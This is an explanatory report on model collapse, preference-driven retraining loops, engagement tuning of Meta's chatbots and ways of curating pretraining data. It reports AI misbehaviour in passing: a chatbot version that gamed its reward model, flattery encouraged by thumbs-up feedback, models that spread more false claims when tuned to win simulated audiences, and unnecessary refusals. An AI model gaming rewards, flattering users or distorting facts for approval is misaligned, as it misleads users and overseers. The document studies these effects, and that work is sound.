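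Researchers tested this on two models with about 1 billion parameters. At each of six stages, the latest model rewrote all the earlier training text, and the researchers added new human text, the same amount each time. The human-written share of the training data fell from 100% to about a sixth.

According to Parker, the models could tolerate more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data. That figure is based on how long a model's accuracy took to fall below 75 percent when tested on facts in the part of the text that the models rewrote at every stage. The preprint's conclusion gives 1.7 instead.

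The results are weaker on broader tests. On Wikipedia text, the Llama model trained with the method scored 1.9 points higher than the ordinarily trained version before either had seen generated text, and 1.7 points higher after five rounds of training on it. Both versions lost more than 6 points over those rounds, so in this comparison the method raised scores but didn't slow their decline.

### Signs of collapse in new models

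If AI text were already broadly damaging new models, they should be getting better at predicting text more slowly, or getting worse at it. Fast improvement while the AI-written share of the web keeps rising would be evidence against a general collapse.

Such improvement wouldn't rule out that AI text does some harm, since better training methods, more computing power or careful filtering could outweigh it.

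A developer who measured a model's average loss on computer code would learn little about its variety in opinion or style. Even on ordinary prose, the average may barely change when a model gets worse at rare cases. If a model gave one in every 1,000 correct tokens a tenth of its earlier probability, the loss on those tokens would rise by 2.3, but the average would rise by only 0.0023.

A developer could test for such losses with a fixed collection of human writing from before 2022 that includes unusual styles and minority views. The developer would track each new model's penalty on the rarest texts separately and check how often the model still produces similar text when nobody asks for it.

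## Repeated training when users select the output

In most experiments on model collapse, new models train on the unfiltered output of earlier ones. Online, people usually select which outputs to publish and share. For example, someone might ask a chatbot for four versions of a post and publish one, which readers then like, share or ignore. If later models train mainly on text that has passed through this popularity selection, their output shifts toward whatever users tend to pick.

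### How picking favorites changes the next model

The image generator Midjourney shows four pictures for each request, and the user enlarges a favorite. JourneyDB, a public dataset, collects only the enlarged pictures. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, work out what happens when developers repeatedly train models on data like this. Each round has three steps:

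1. The current model produces K samples.
2. A user picks one. The chance of picking a sample x is exp(r(x)) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all K samples, where the reward r measures how much users like a sample.
3. The next model learns to produce samples like the winners.

If K is large, the sum in step 2 is almost the same for every set of samples, at about K times the average of exp(r). A text's chance of winning then depends only on its own reward, which gives

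pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · exp(r(x)) / Eₜ[exp(r)]

Here pₜ(x) is the probability that the model in round t writes x, and Eₜ is the average over everything that model writes. The formula multiplies each text's probability by exp(r), then divides by the average so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose 20 percent of a model's posts are hook-driven, and users are twice as likely to pick one of these as a plain post. If the model is retrained each round on the posts users pick as their favorites, the odds of a hook-driven post double each time, from 1:4 to 1:2, 1:1, 2:1 and 4:1. After four rounds, 80 percent of its posts are hook-driven.

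The change is slower with fewer candidates, because users often see only posts of the same kind. If they choose between two posts at a time, the share reaches 47 percent after four rounds.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(r) rises each round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of exp(r). The average stops rising only when every text has the same reward, so the variance eventually falls to zero. In the example, the variance grows until half of the posts are hook-driven, then shrinks.

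In theory, selection alone leaves a model that writes only the best-liked kinds of text the first model could write. These keep their original proportions to one another, so variety remains among equally popular texts.

### Preference optimization that nobody set up

After t rounds, each text's original probability has been multiplied by exp(r) t times, so pₜ(x) is proportional to p₀(x) · exp(t · r(x)). The same formula describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method of post-training. In RLHF, a developer fits a reward to people's choices between answers, then trains the model to maximize

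average reward − β · (divergence from the original model)

The optimal RLHF model assigns each text x a probability proportional to p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β), where p₀ is the original model's distribution, r is the reward, and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from p₀. When users choose from many candidates, t rounds of retraining on the texts they pick therefore have the same effect as RLHF with β = 1/t. The retraining doesn't require the rewards or the rejected texts.

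A developer using RLHF chooses β to limit how far training moves the model, and can test the result before release. When models are repeatedly trained on outputs that users select, β falls from 1 to 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so the limit weakens every round, and nobody decides when to stop.

### Adding reference data

Reference data is text from a fixed outside source, usually human-written, that developers mix into each round of training. Suppose it makes up half of the training data in the example and is always 20 percent hook-driven. If s is the current hook-driven share of the model's output, the next share is

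½ · 0.20 + ½ · 2s/(1 + s)

The share stops changing when s² − 0.1s − 0.1 = 0, which gives about 37 percent.

| Round | Many candidates | Two candidates | Many candidates, half reference data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 25% | 27% |
| 2 | 50% | 32% | 31% |
| 3 | 67% | 39% | 34% |
| 4 | 80% | 47% | 35% |
| Long run | 100% | 100% | 37% |

Reference data prevents a takeover, but the share still nearly doubles. Ferbach and colleagues prove more generally that the average of exp(r) stays above its level in the reference data and that the model's distance from that data stays bounded. Their bound on the distance applies only if selected samples make up less than 1/K of the training data, or under a quarter when users choose among four.

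An experiment illustrated the theory with an image model trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, the model made 50,000 images and a program kept 2,500, using a reward computed from an image classifier in place of users' choices. When the reward was the classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane, the model's output collapsed to airplanes.

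When the reward was the classifier's confidence regardless of class, the classes still became increasingly unequal in size. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, so selecting for confidence also selected for those classes. Similarly, if readers pick the clearest explanations, subjects that are hard to explain could become rarer. When two-thirds of the training images were real, the classes stayed roughly even, while the average reward rose and then leveled off.

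### Malicious and mixed preferences

Some of the people selecting outputs may want to do harm. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) consider a company that pays people to pick bad outputs from a competitor's model. The model still improves for genuine users if the malicious choices correlate positively with what those users like. If the correlation is negative, improvement isn't guaranteed, and adding real data isn't a sufficient defense.

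The same mathematics applies to honest users with different tastes. Suppose a share φ of picks comes from people who are twice as likely to pick a hook-driven post as a plain one, and the rest from people with the opposite preference. With many candidates and no reference data, the long-run share of hook-driven posts is 3φ − 1 when φ is between one-third and two-thirds. Hook-driven posts disappear if φ is below that range and eventually make up all posts if it is above.

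| Picks from people who prefer hooks | Long-run share of hook-driven posts |
| --- | --- |
| 30% | 0% |
| 40% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 80% |

When users' tastes differ, repeated training can therefore preserve variety even without reference data, but it exaggerates the majority's preference. If the 40 percent who prefer hooks were paid accounts, a fifth of posts would still use hooks even though all genuine users preferred plain posts.

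### Tastes that follow the model

Users may also come to like what they see often. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026), users' tastes move part of the way toward the average features of the model's output after every round. Without reference data, the process can settle on any single item, depending on the starting point. The model then produces only that item, and users prefer it to all others.

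Wei and colleagues describe this as lock-in on an item with an early lead, but their proof requires a very large lead. If the items have unrelated features, that item must already make up more than 87.5 percent of the output, and users' tastes must already be close to it.

They also prove that enough reference data leads to a single stable outcome from any starting point. Their condition is

η(Lₚ + 2L_w) < 1

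Here η is the share of selected samples in the training data. Lₚ limits how much a change in the model's output can affect the next round, and L_w does the same for a change in tastes. Both grow rapidly as users become more consistent in their choices. If users are twice as likely to pick an item that fully matches their taste as they are to pick an unrelated one, the bracket comes to about 92, so selected samples can make up at most about 1 percent of the training data.

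This is a worst-case condition, and much less reference data may be enough. In the researchers' experiments, the simulated users were so consistent that the condition would allow fewer than one selected sample in ten billion. Yet when 10 percent of the samples were selected, the results from different starting points were similar.

In the main image experiment on CIFAR-10, simulated users who initially preferred airplanes raised the airplane share from about 10 percent to over 95 percent in 20 rounds. Users who initially preferred cats pushed the model toward cats. When half the training images were real, the airplane share leveled off at around 50 percent, and at 90 percent real images, all ten classes kept nearly equal shares.

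The researchers repeated the test with a small version of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on AG News, a collection of news texts on four subjects. When users preferred sports and the model trained only on selected texts, sports made up more than 90 percent of its output after ten rounds. The results matched the theory less closely than they had for images. GPT-2 did not write about the four subjects equally often even when it trained only on real articles divided equally among them.

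All of these users were simulated with formulas, and their tastes moved only 1 percent of the way toward the model's output each round. The experiments therefore mainly show that selection amplifies an existing taste. They are weak evidence about tastes that change because of AI.

### Lock-in of beliefs

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study a related feedback loop that doesn't require users to choose between outputs. A chatbot learns its users' beliefs and repeats them, and the users treat its answers as independent evidence. The users thus count their own opinions twice and become more confident in them. The chatbot then learns these more confident opinions, and early errors can grow.

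In one mathematical model, N − 1 users and one chatbot estimate an unknown quantity. The chatbot gives each user's belief a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the chatbot's belief a weight of λ₂. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, the group becomes confident in a wrong answer. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. People may give each opinion less weight in a larger group, which would make the threshold harder to reach. Fact-checking and knowledge from sources other than users also make a confident wrong answer less likely.

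The researchers also had 100 AI agents repeatedly consult an AI "authority" that summarized the group's views. The group converged near one extreme on all four topics tested. But AI agents' views may shift more easily than people's.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a log of about 838,000 conversations with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The variety of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in users' messages fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downward at all three version changes they could test, as their hypothesis predicts. When they followed individual heavy users, all six measures of variety pointed to a decline after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

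Other changes around the same dates could explain these drops, and the researchers describe the evidence as early-stage. A better test would be to randomly give some users a chatbot trained on recent conversations.

### Training on a simulated audience's choices

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models directly on text that simulated readers preferred. Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, each with about 8 billion parameters, wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles. For each source, GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 readers, who chose between two versions. The researchers then trained the model on the winning versions. A second method, which usually won over more readers, also trained the model to predict the readers' comments.

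GPT-4o checked the results for misrepresentation or disinformation. The table shows results for the second method. Win rates compare the trained model with the original, so 50 percent would mean no gain.

| Task and model | Win rate | False claims before | False claims after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
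| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims increased in five of the six cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. Qwen's social media posts changed most. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80.

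The increase did not occur in every case. Llama's social media posts became more accurate and won over more readers. When El and Zou described the simulated readers by age, income and similar traits instead of by biography, election disinformation didn't change on average. Misrepresentation in sales and populist rhetoric in campaigns increased with both kinds of description.

The simulated audience's preferences seem fairly realistic in at least one case. Real people chose the trained Llama model's sales pitches over the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent, close to the simulated result. But El and Zou note that real users can draw on outside knowledge and penalize fabrications, which could reduce the rise in false claims. The experiment covers only one round of training, so it doesn't show whether false claims would keep increasing in later rounds.

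### Engagement tuning in Meta's chatbots

Meta has run a similar loop with real users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The company developed seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and deployed eight afterwards. Seven of those eight increased engagement in week-long randomized tests. The largest gains were 8.8 percent in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4 percent in how much active users engaged with them.

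In each cycle, Meta collected conversations and asked trained annotators which of two replies was more engaging. A reward model learned to predict their choices. Meta then generated several replies to each prompt, trained the next version on the one the reward model scored highest, and applied reinforcement learning. Training on the highest-scoring reply is much like picking a winner among K samples, except that the choice is automated.

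This training went wrong with the twelfth version. The reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7 percent of comparisons on user conversations, but in only 43.7 percent on internal ones. In the randomized test, regular use hardly changed and active users engaged 2.9 percent less. The model had learned to write replies that the reward model scored highly instead of replies that users liked, and it used far more emojis. The developers now aim to keep the share of comparisons that a new version wins below 65 percent.

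Nie and colleagues report correcting several other faults:

- Endless repetition fell by 57.8 percent.
- Overused phrases such as "OMG" fell by 60 percent.
- Failures to answer in Hindi when users wrote in Hindi fell from 75 to 1.5 percent in a difficult test.

They also found that users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. Training directly on thumbs-ups would therefore have encouraged flattery, so they used these reactions only to help choose training examples.

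A model's habit can persist even after selection stops favoring it. In one test, the researchers removed all emojis from the replies before the reward model scored them, but the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48. They concluded that the model was copying emojis from earlier in the conversations.

The engagement figures measure use, so they do not show whether people were glad they had spent the time. The seventh version was also less capable than the Llama model it started from, scoring 50.5 rather than 68.0 percent on a difficult mathematics test and 66.6 rather than 86.0 percent on a programming test.

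### When selection improves text

Ferbach and colleagues' result applies to anything users like. If readers are twice as likely to pick a well-sourced explanation, the share of such explanations also rises from 20 to 80 percent in four rounds. Ferbach and colleagues cite several studies in which adding selected synthetic data improved image classifiers and generative models. People also tend to reject garbled or repetitive text, which could slow some forms of model collapse.

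Meta's chatbot improved in ways users would probably endorse. Violations of a character's instructions fell from 26.6 percent in the second version to 5.8 percent in the eighth. Unnecessary refusals in user conversations fell from over 20 percent to under 5 percent by the last version.

What people engage with can differ from what they endorse, as the Twitter audits found. Selection also reduces variety, even when it rewards something good. It probably helps most with faults that readers notice immediately, such as a refusal or a garbled sentence. It is less likely to remove a wrong death toll, because few readers check the number.

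### How the web differs from the theory

In Ferbach and colleagues' model, rejected texts are left out of later training data, but on the web, a post that nobody likes usually stays online, and a crawler may copy it along with the popular ones. The model is a better description of what happens before publication, when someone asks an AI for several drafts and posts only one. The rejected drafts never reach the web, and the person may choose the draft they expect an audience to like.

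Many models also learn from one another's text. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) finds that when they do, stronger selection doesn't necessarily bring a model closer to its users' preferences. Part of each model's training data reflects the choices of other models' users, who may have different preferences.

Human writing can act as reference data, but it changes as writers adapt to what gets attention, as the experiments on likes suggest they do. If the reference data in the earlier example became 30 percent hook-driven instead of 20, the hook-driven share of the model's output would settle at about 47 percent instead of 37.

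Developers' filters can cancel the effect of selection or strengthen it. If a filter kept hook-driven posts half as often as plain ones in every round, it would offset users' preference for them, and their share would stay at 20 percent without any reference data. If it kept them twice as often as plain ones, their share would reach 80 percent in two rounds instead of four.

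## Ways to curate training data against these effects

A filter can offset users' preference for hooks only if it reliably distinguishes hook-driven pages from plain ones. Developers can also use older sources, change the mix of page types, label pages or rewrite them. Researchers don't seem to have tested any of these methods on hook-driven text in a full pretraining run. The closest evidence comes from studies of tweets, toxic posts and AI-written pages.

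### Screening by engagement or style

A developer who has engagement figures can drop posts above a threshold or give them less weight in training. Xing and colleagues suggest this kind of screening for continual pretraining. It takes almost no extra work when the figures come with the text, but most crawled pages lack them because a crawler that copies an article doesn't record how often people shared it on Facebook. The method is therefore mainly available to platforms and to companies that license their posts.

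Popular text can also be good. In Xing and colleagues' data, quality labels for tweets correlated at 0.49 with human judgments, but at no more than 0.36 with tweet length or popularity. OpenAI used Reddit votes to find pages worth keeping. Screening out popular posts may also help little where they are rare, since Llama 3 8B did about as well with 20 percent popular tweets in its training data as with none.

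A style screen works on any page because it needs only the text. Developers have a language model label a sample of pages for clickbait wording, exaggeration and similar features, then train a cheaper classifier to reproduce the labels. The main weakness is accuracy, since GPT-4o-mini's labels in the tweet experiment matched human ones only 76 percent of the time. Suppose a classifier is right that often about both kinds of page, and 100 of 1,000 pages are hook-driven. It removes 76 of the hook-driven pages and 216 of the 900 plain ones. The hook-driven share falls from 10 to 3.4 percent, but the developer loses almost a quarter of the plain pages.

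Giving the flagged pages a quarter of their normal weight, instead of dropping them, would leave a hook-driven share of 5.5 percent and keep some of the content of mislabeled pages. Neither dropping pages nor reducing their weight helps much with well-disguised hooks.

### Detectors, watermarks and old archives

AI-text detectors address a different problem, the loss of variety from repeated training on model output. The open detector that Visokay and colleagues used caught 72 percent of AI texts in one English benchmark and 36 percent of those in other languages. Its false-alarm rates were 4.5 percent on English-only pages and 28.5 percent on pages that mixed English with another language.

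The table shows what happens to 1,000 pages, 250 of them AI-written, if a developer removes every page the detector flags. It assumes that the detector also catches 72 percent of AI-written mixed-language pages and wrongly flags 1 percent of human-written pages in other languages, the rate the researchers aimed for when they set its threshold.

| Pages | AI pages left | Human pages left | AI share afterward |
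| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English only | 70 | 716 | 8.9% |
| English and another language | 70 | 536 | 11.5% |
| Other languages | 160 | 743 | 17.7% |

The detector removes most of the AI text and few human pages when the pages are English-only, but it removes more human pages than AI ones when the pages mix languages. Its false alarms also cluster within websites, perhaps because it reacts to a site's template, so filtering could remove almost all of some sites from the corpus.

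In the English benchmark, a commercial detector from the same company caught 64 percent of the AI texts that the open one missed. Using both would cut the AI share of English-only pages to about 3 percent, but the company charges by the word for the commercial one. The open detector is free and processed 30 pages per second. At that speed, one copy would need more than three years to check the 3.15 billion documents in Olmo 3's web mix, though a developer could run many copies in parallel.

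These catch rates may not last. Models from around 2023 produced much of the AI text in the benchmark. Xia and colleagues also found no single linguistic feature that explained all of their detectors' failures on unfamiliar text, which makes it hard to predict which pages a detector will get wrong. The AI pages that detectors miss are also likely to be the ones that most resemble human writing.

The open detector also flagged 94 percent of a set of essays and scientific texts that people had written with AI. Removing such texts removes the ideas that people put into them.

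Watermarks could be more reliable where AI companies cooperate. In one common design, a secret key splits the possible next tokens in half at every step, and the model slightly favors one half. Anyone with the key can later count the favored tokens. A human text of 200 tokens would contain about 100 of them by chance, give or take 7, and fewer than one in 50,000 such texts would reach 130. But a developer needs the key or a checking service for every model whose text is online. People can also run openly released models without a watermark, and paraphrasing weakens the signal.

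The simplest way to avoid AI text is to use archives from before 2022. An average archive in Visokay and colleagues' study holds 1.59 billion pages with enough text to analyze, although many pages appear in more than one archive. But old archives contain nothing about later events, and they still contain hooks. Upworthy was testing clickbait headlines long before 2022, and headlines at ordinary newspapers had already become more like clickbait.

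### Changing the mix of topics and formats

Developers can also keep all kinds of pages but change their proportions. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, present a system called WebOrganizer that does this in four steps:

1. A large language model assigns sample pages to one of 24 topics, such as health, and one of 24 formats, such as tutorials or listicles (articles in the form of a list). A small classifier learns from these labels and sorts 200 billion tokens of web text.
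2. The researchers train 512 tiny models on random mixtures of topics and another 512 on random mixtures of formats. They measure how well each model predicts the correct answers to two tests: MMLU, which covers academic knowledge, and HellaSwag, which covers everyday situations.
3. A statistical program learns to predict these results from the proportions in the mixture. It then searches for the best mixture, without raising any category above 6.5 times its original share.
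4. The researchers multiply the topic and format weights and train a larger model on the result.

Training each set of 512 tiny models took about 360 hours on a high-end graphics processor, which is little computing time compared with training a commercial model. The reweighted mix raised the average score of a model with 1 billion parameters from 51.6 to 54.6 percent on nine tests. The average was 54.2 percent with FineWeb-Edu's filter alone and 56.2 percent with the filter and the new weights combined.

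The shares of some formats changed a great deal:

| Format | Web text before selection | Mix tuned to both tests | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Listicles | 3.1% | 5.7% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Spam and ads | 2.2% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 6.2% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Tutorials | 3.6% | 20.3% | 6.7% | 5.1% |
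| Academic writing | 2.7% | 16.9% | 9.7% | 4.9% |

The tuned mix removed spam but nearly doubled the share of listicles, a format closely associated with clickbait. The increase may be partly noise. When Wettig and colleagues tuned the mix to just one of the two tests, the share fell to 2.0 or 2.5 percent, and they warn that the predictions are sensitive to noise. Format is also only a rough guide to whether a text uses hooks, since a list of four places to visit can be plain and a news article can open with a hook.

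The tuned mix also cut creative writing by more than four-fifths, because stories and poems do little to improve scores on either test. The method optimizes whatever the developer measures, so a developer could replace the two tests with readers' judgments of whether a model's answers were worth their time. Someone would then have to decide which readers' judgments to count.

### Reference collections

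Ferbach and colleagues showed theoretically why a fixed body of human text limits drift when models train repeatedly on selected output. Encyclopedias, research papers and library books are natural candidates for this text because votes and feeds had little influence on what went into them. Their limited size is a difficulty, since the academic documents available to Olmo 3's developers would have filled only about a sixth of the model's pretraining mix, and Wikipedia far less.

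Libraries can add more text. Harvard's library released almost a million public-domain books in 2025, with about 242 billion tokens. To make these books half of a training mix the size of Olmo 3's, a developer would have to repeat each one about 12 times. But in continual pretraining, the books could supply half of a 100-billion-token update without repetition.

Public-domain books are mostly old, so they contain a wide range of styles but also outdated facts and attitudes. Relying heavily on them would replace one unrepresentative sample with another.

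### Labeling pages instead of deleting them

A model can learn what hook-driven text looks like without writing it by default if the developer labels such text during training. The model then learns separate word probabilities for each label. Suppose a third of pages are hook-driven, and "The results were" continues with "shocking" 80 percent of the time on those pages and 5 percent of the time on plain ones. A model trained without labels learns the average, 30 percent, while one trained with labels gives "shocking" a 5 percent probability when the prompt carries the "plain" label. Labeling mistakes weaken the effect. If a tenth of the pages labeled "plain" are hook-driven, that probability rises to 12.5 percent.

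In 2023, Korbak and colleagues tested this idea, called conditional training, by labeling pretraining text according to scores that represented human preferences. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that this produced less toxic models than fine-tuning did, for models of around 100 million parameters. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* tested a related method that starts each training text with a label marking it as toxic or non-toxic. At test time, a "non-toxic" label reduced the average toxicity score from 41.4 to 19.0 on one set of prompts, but only from 31.2 to 30.1 on another.

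A label can identify a page's source without judging the page. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called MeCo, which puts each page's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text. MeCo uses these tags for the first 90 percent of training and drops them for the last 10 percent so that the model also works without them. The model is not trained to predict the tags themselves.

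MeCo takes almost no extra work, because web crawls already record page addresses. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained with MeCo on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 percent on ten tests, compared with 55.7 percent for an ordinary model trained on the same number of tokens. The ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to match it. Meaningless codes also worked as tags, so the benefit seems to come mainly from grouping pages by source.

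Tags can also steer a model after training. On a test of common sense, the MeCo model scored 60.9 percent when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site and 53.6 percent when it began with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address made the model's output less toxic. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, but they found gains with models of four sizes and with three corpora.

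Without a tag, the model writes like the untagged mix of pages from the end of its training, including the hooks. A developer could use only plain pages in that last stage to make plain writing the default. This would still require a style classifier, but the classifier would have to sort only a tenth of the text. It is also unclear how much of the source tags' effect would survive post-training.

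### Rewriting pages

Developers can rewrite a page to change its presentation while trying to keep its information. For example, a language model could turn "I threw out my starter after learning this" into a paragraph that says what the baker learned.

Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful web pages in this way. They rated pages from 0 to 5 for risk with the help of a classifier trained on 10,000 pages labeled by GPT-4. They then used Llama 3.1 8B, with 12 prompts, to rewrite risky pages as lessons, podcasts and other formats that explain the danger or give context. This produced more than 100 billion tokens. By common rules of thumb, generating that much text with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about as much computation as training the researchers' 1.7-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens.

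The researchers pretrained models on different versions of the data and gave them all the same safety training. They then trained the models on school mathematics, a harmless subject that can still weaken a model's refusals, and counted how often the models complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests the model complied with |
| --- | --- |
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
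| Safest pages and rewritten risky pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with dialogues that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, with texts explaining why such requests are harmful | 20.0% |

Rewriting therefore did better than deletion by about 10 percentage points, and scores on standard tests stayed close to those of a model trained on raw web text. The last two rows are weaker evidence about rewriting itself, because a dialogue that refuses a harmful request is close to what the final test measures. When the researchers also added a warning tag inside harmful passages, in combination with the other changes, the rate fell to about 8 percent, compared with about 30 percent when they used the tags only in fine-tuning. The paper is inconsistent about whether the models also refuse harmless requests more often.

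Rewriting can lose facts. In one of the paper's examples, the model turned a page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation between a parent and a child. The published excerpt of that conversation mentions neither the year nor the place. Rewriting can also add errors. At the rate in the CHASE simulation, rewriting a million pages would add about 34,000 unsupported claims.

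The other risk is a uniform style. If one model rewrites 100 billion tokens, its style spreads through the corpus even when the facts come from many different people. Using 12 prompts probably helps, but all the texts still come from the same model. Rewriting only the pages that fail a style screen would limit this effect.

### Whether to remove bad text at all

The rise from 38.8 to 43.8 percent suggests that a model can become less safe when it never sees harmful text. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* goes further and argues for keeping some of that text in its raw form. The researchers trained models with 1 billion parameters on C4, a cleaned web corpus, and added posts from 4chan. They kept the amount of clean text constant and raised the 4chan share from 0 to 25 percent. They then tried several ways of making the finished models less toxic:

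| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, clean text only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful answers | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering a model away from toxicity means finding the direction in its internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushing the activity the other way while the model writes. This works best if that direction doesn't overlap much with the directions for other concepts. In a toy model, the direction for a rare pattern overlapped less with other directions as the pattern became more common in the training data.

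Adding 4chan text to the training data made the untreated model more toxic but every treated model less toxic. Strong steering made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, and the loss was about twice as large for the model trained with 4chan posts as for the one trained only on clean text. Weak steering avoided most of this damage and still left the 4chan model less toxic than the clean model under strong steering. An earlier study, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), also found that removing toxic text made a model worse at recognizing toxicity, and that filtering for quality made a model's output more toxic.

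Both sides of this dispute observe that post-training hides unwanted behavior without erasing it, and neither supports merely deleting harmful text. Maini and colleagues conclude that developers should replace raw harmful text before the model learns from it. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* concludes that, since the knowledge will remain anyway, the model should represent it clearly enough for developers to control.

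Maini and colleagues also tested whether safe behavior survives further training, but the 4chan experiments did not. This matters for models that developers update regularly, because Xing and colleagues found that even retraining on tweets with no reactions made Llama more likely to comply with harmful requests. Researchers could find out whether the treated 4chan models keep their advantage by training them on school mathematics and measuring their toxicity again.

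Filtering probably poses little danger of removing too many hooks. The style screen in the earlier example missed 24 of every 100 hook-driven pages, so the training data would still include many of them. The loss of plain pages is a more serious problem with heavy filtering.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it needs | Best evidence | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement screen | Counts of likes, shares and replies | Training only on popular tweets harmed small models | Most crawled pages have no counts, and popular text can be good |
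| Style screen | Labeled examples and a classifier | Labels matched human ones 76% of the time | Removes many plain pages |
| AI-text detector | A classifier run on every page | Caught 72% of AI text in an English benchmark | Many false alarms on mixed-language pages |
| Watermark | Cooperation from AI companies | Very few false alarms in theory | Misses models without one |
| Pre-2022 archives | Dated crawls | Almost no AI text | Out of date, and full of older clickbait |
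| Topic and format weights | About 1,000 tiny training runs | Test average rose by 3 points | Optimizes only what the tests measure |
| Reference collections | Licensed or public-domain text | Limits drift in theory and small experiments | Too small for a full corpus |
| Source tags | Web addresses | Same scores with a third less data | Little control when the prompt has no tag |
| Rewriting | A language model and much computation | About 10 points safer than deletion | Lost facts and a uniform style |

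Some of these methods conflict. A detector would flag many of the pages a developer has rewritten, so the developer has to record which pages those are. Other methods work well together, such as filtering and source tags. A developer can add the tags to an already filtered corpus because tagging doesn't require judging quality.

### What post-training can fix

Correcting many of the habits that users notice can wait until post-training. Some are easier to change than others because the formula for RLHF multiplies the original odds of each kind of answer by a factor that depends on its reward. Cutting hook-driven answers from 20 percent to 1 percent requires dividing their odds by about 25. Raising a view from one answer in a million to one in a hundred requires multiplying its odds by about 10,000, and no factor can produce an answer whose original probability is zero.

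Post-training is well suited to suppressing clickbait, flattery and overused phrases, as Meta did with phrases such as "OMG," but not to restoring rare views, unusual styles or facts that are missing from the corpus. A developer with a limited curation budget should probably spend more of it on keeping text that contains these than on removing every attention-grabbing line.

A developer who retrains a chatbot on recent posts should then repeat the post-training that suppressed its old habits and test whether they have returned.

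## Whose considered values a training corpus should represent

Every method of curation needs a target. A developer who gives less weight to pages full of hooks must decide what should take their place. Calling the result "representative" doesn't answer that question, because a corpus can represent what people post, the people themselves, or what they would endorse if they were well informed and had time to reflect.

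### One dispute, three corpora

Suppose a town of 1,000 adults argues online about replacing parking on its main street with a bike lane. Of the adults, 500 favor the lane, 300 oppose it and 200 have no opinion. They write 1,000 posts. Fifty of the opponents write 800 of them. Of the other 200 posts, 120 are for the lane and 80 are against it.

The town then invites a random group of residents to spend two weekends on the question. They study traffic counts, hear from cyclists and shopkeepers, and learn that the bakery needs somewhere to unload flour. By the end, 55 percent want a lane with loading bays, 25 percent want the lane as planned and 20 percent want to keep the parking.

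| What the corpus represents | Keep the parking | Lane as planned | Lane with loading bays | No opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Posts | 88% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| People | 30% | 50% | 0% | 20% |
| Considered views | 20% | 25% | 55% | 0% |

A developer could weight the posts to represent people rather than the number of posts, counting each post against the lane as about a third of a post and each post for it as about four. But weighting can't add text from the 200 residents who wrote nothing, or text about loading bays, which nobody had thought of.

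"Considered views" can also mean either people's conclusions about an issue or their views on what a model should be trained on. Residents who end up wanting loading bays may still want a model to learn the best arguments for parking, so a survey of their conclusions doesn't show what they would want it trained on.

### Who writes the posts

The town's imbalance is realistic. Pew Research Center (2024) found that the most active quarter of American adults on TikTok make 98 percent of the public videos posted by American adults there, while the typical user rarely or never posts. Social Media Today reports that an earlier Pew study of Twitter found that about 25 percent of American users produced 97 percent of tweets. Only 14 percent of these heavy users' posts were original tweets, but they would still have written about 82 percent of the original tweets even if everything the other users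 posted was original.

People who post can resemble other users in many ways. Marketing Brew's *A minority of TikTok users are responsible for most of the platform's content* (2024) quotes Pew's finding that the share of TikTok users who had ever posted did not differ significantly by gender, party or education. That comparison doesn't cover opinions, or differences between occasional and heavy posters. The town's 50 opponents could be typical in age and schooling but unusual in how much they care about parking.

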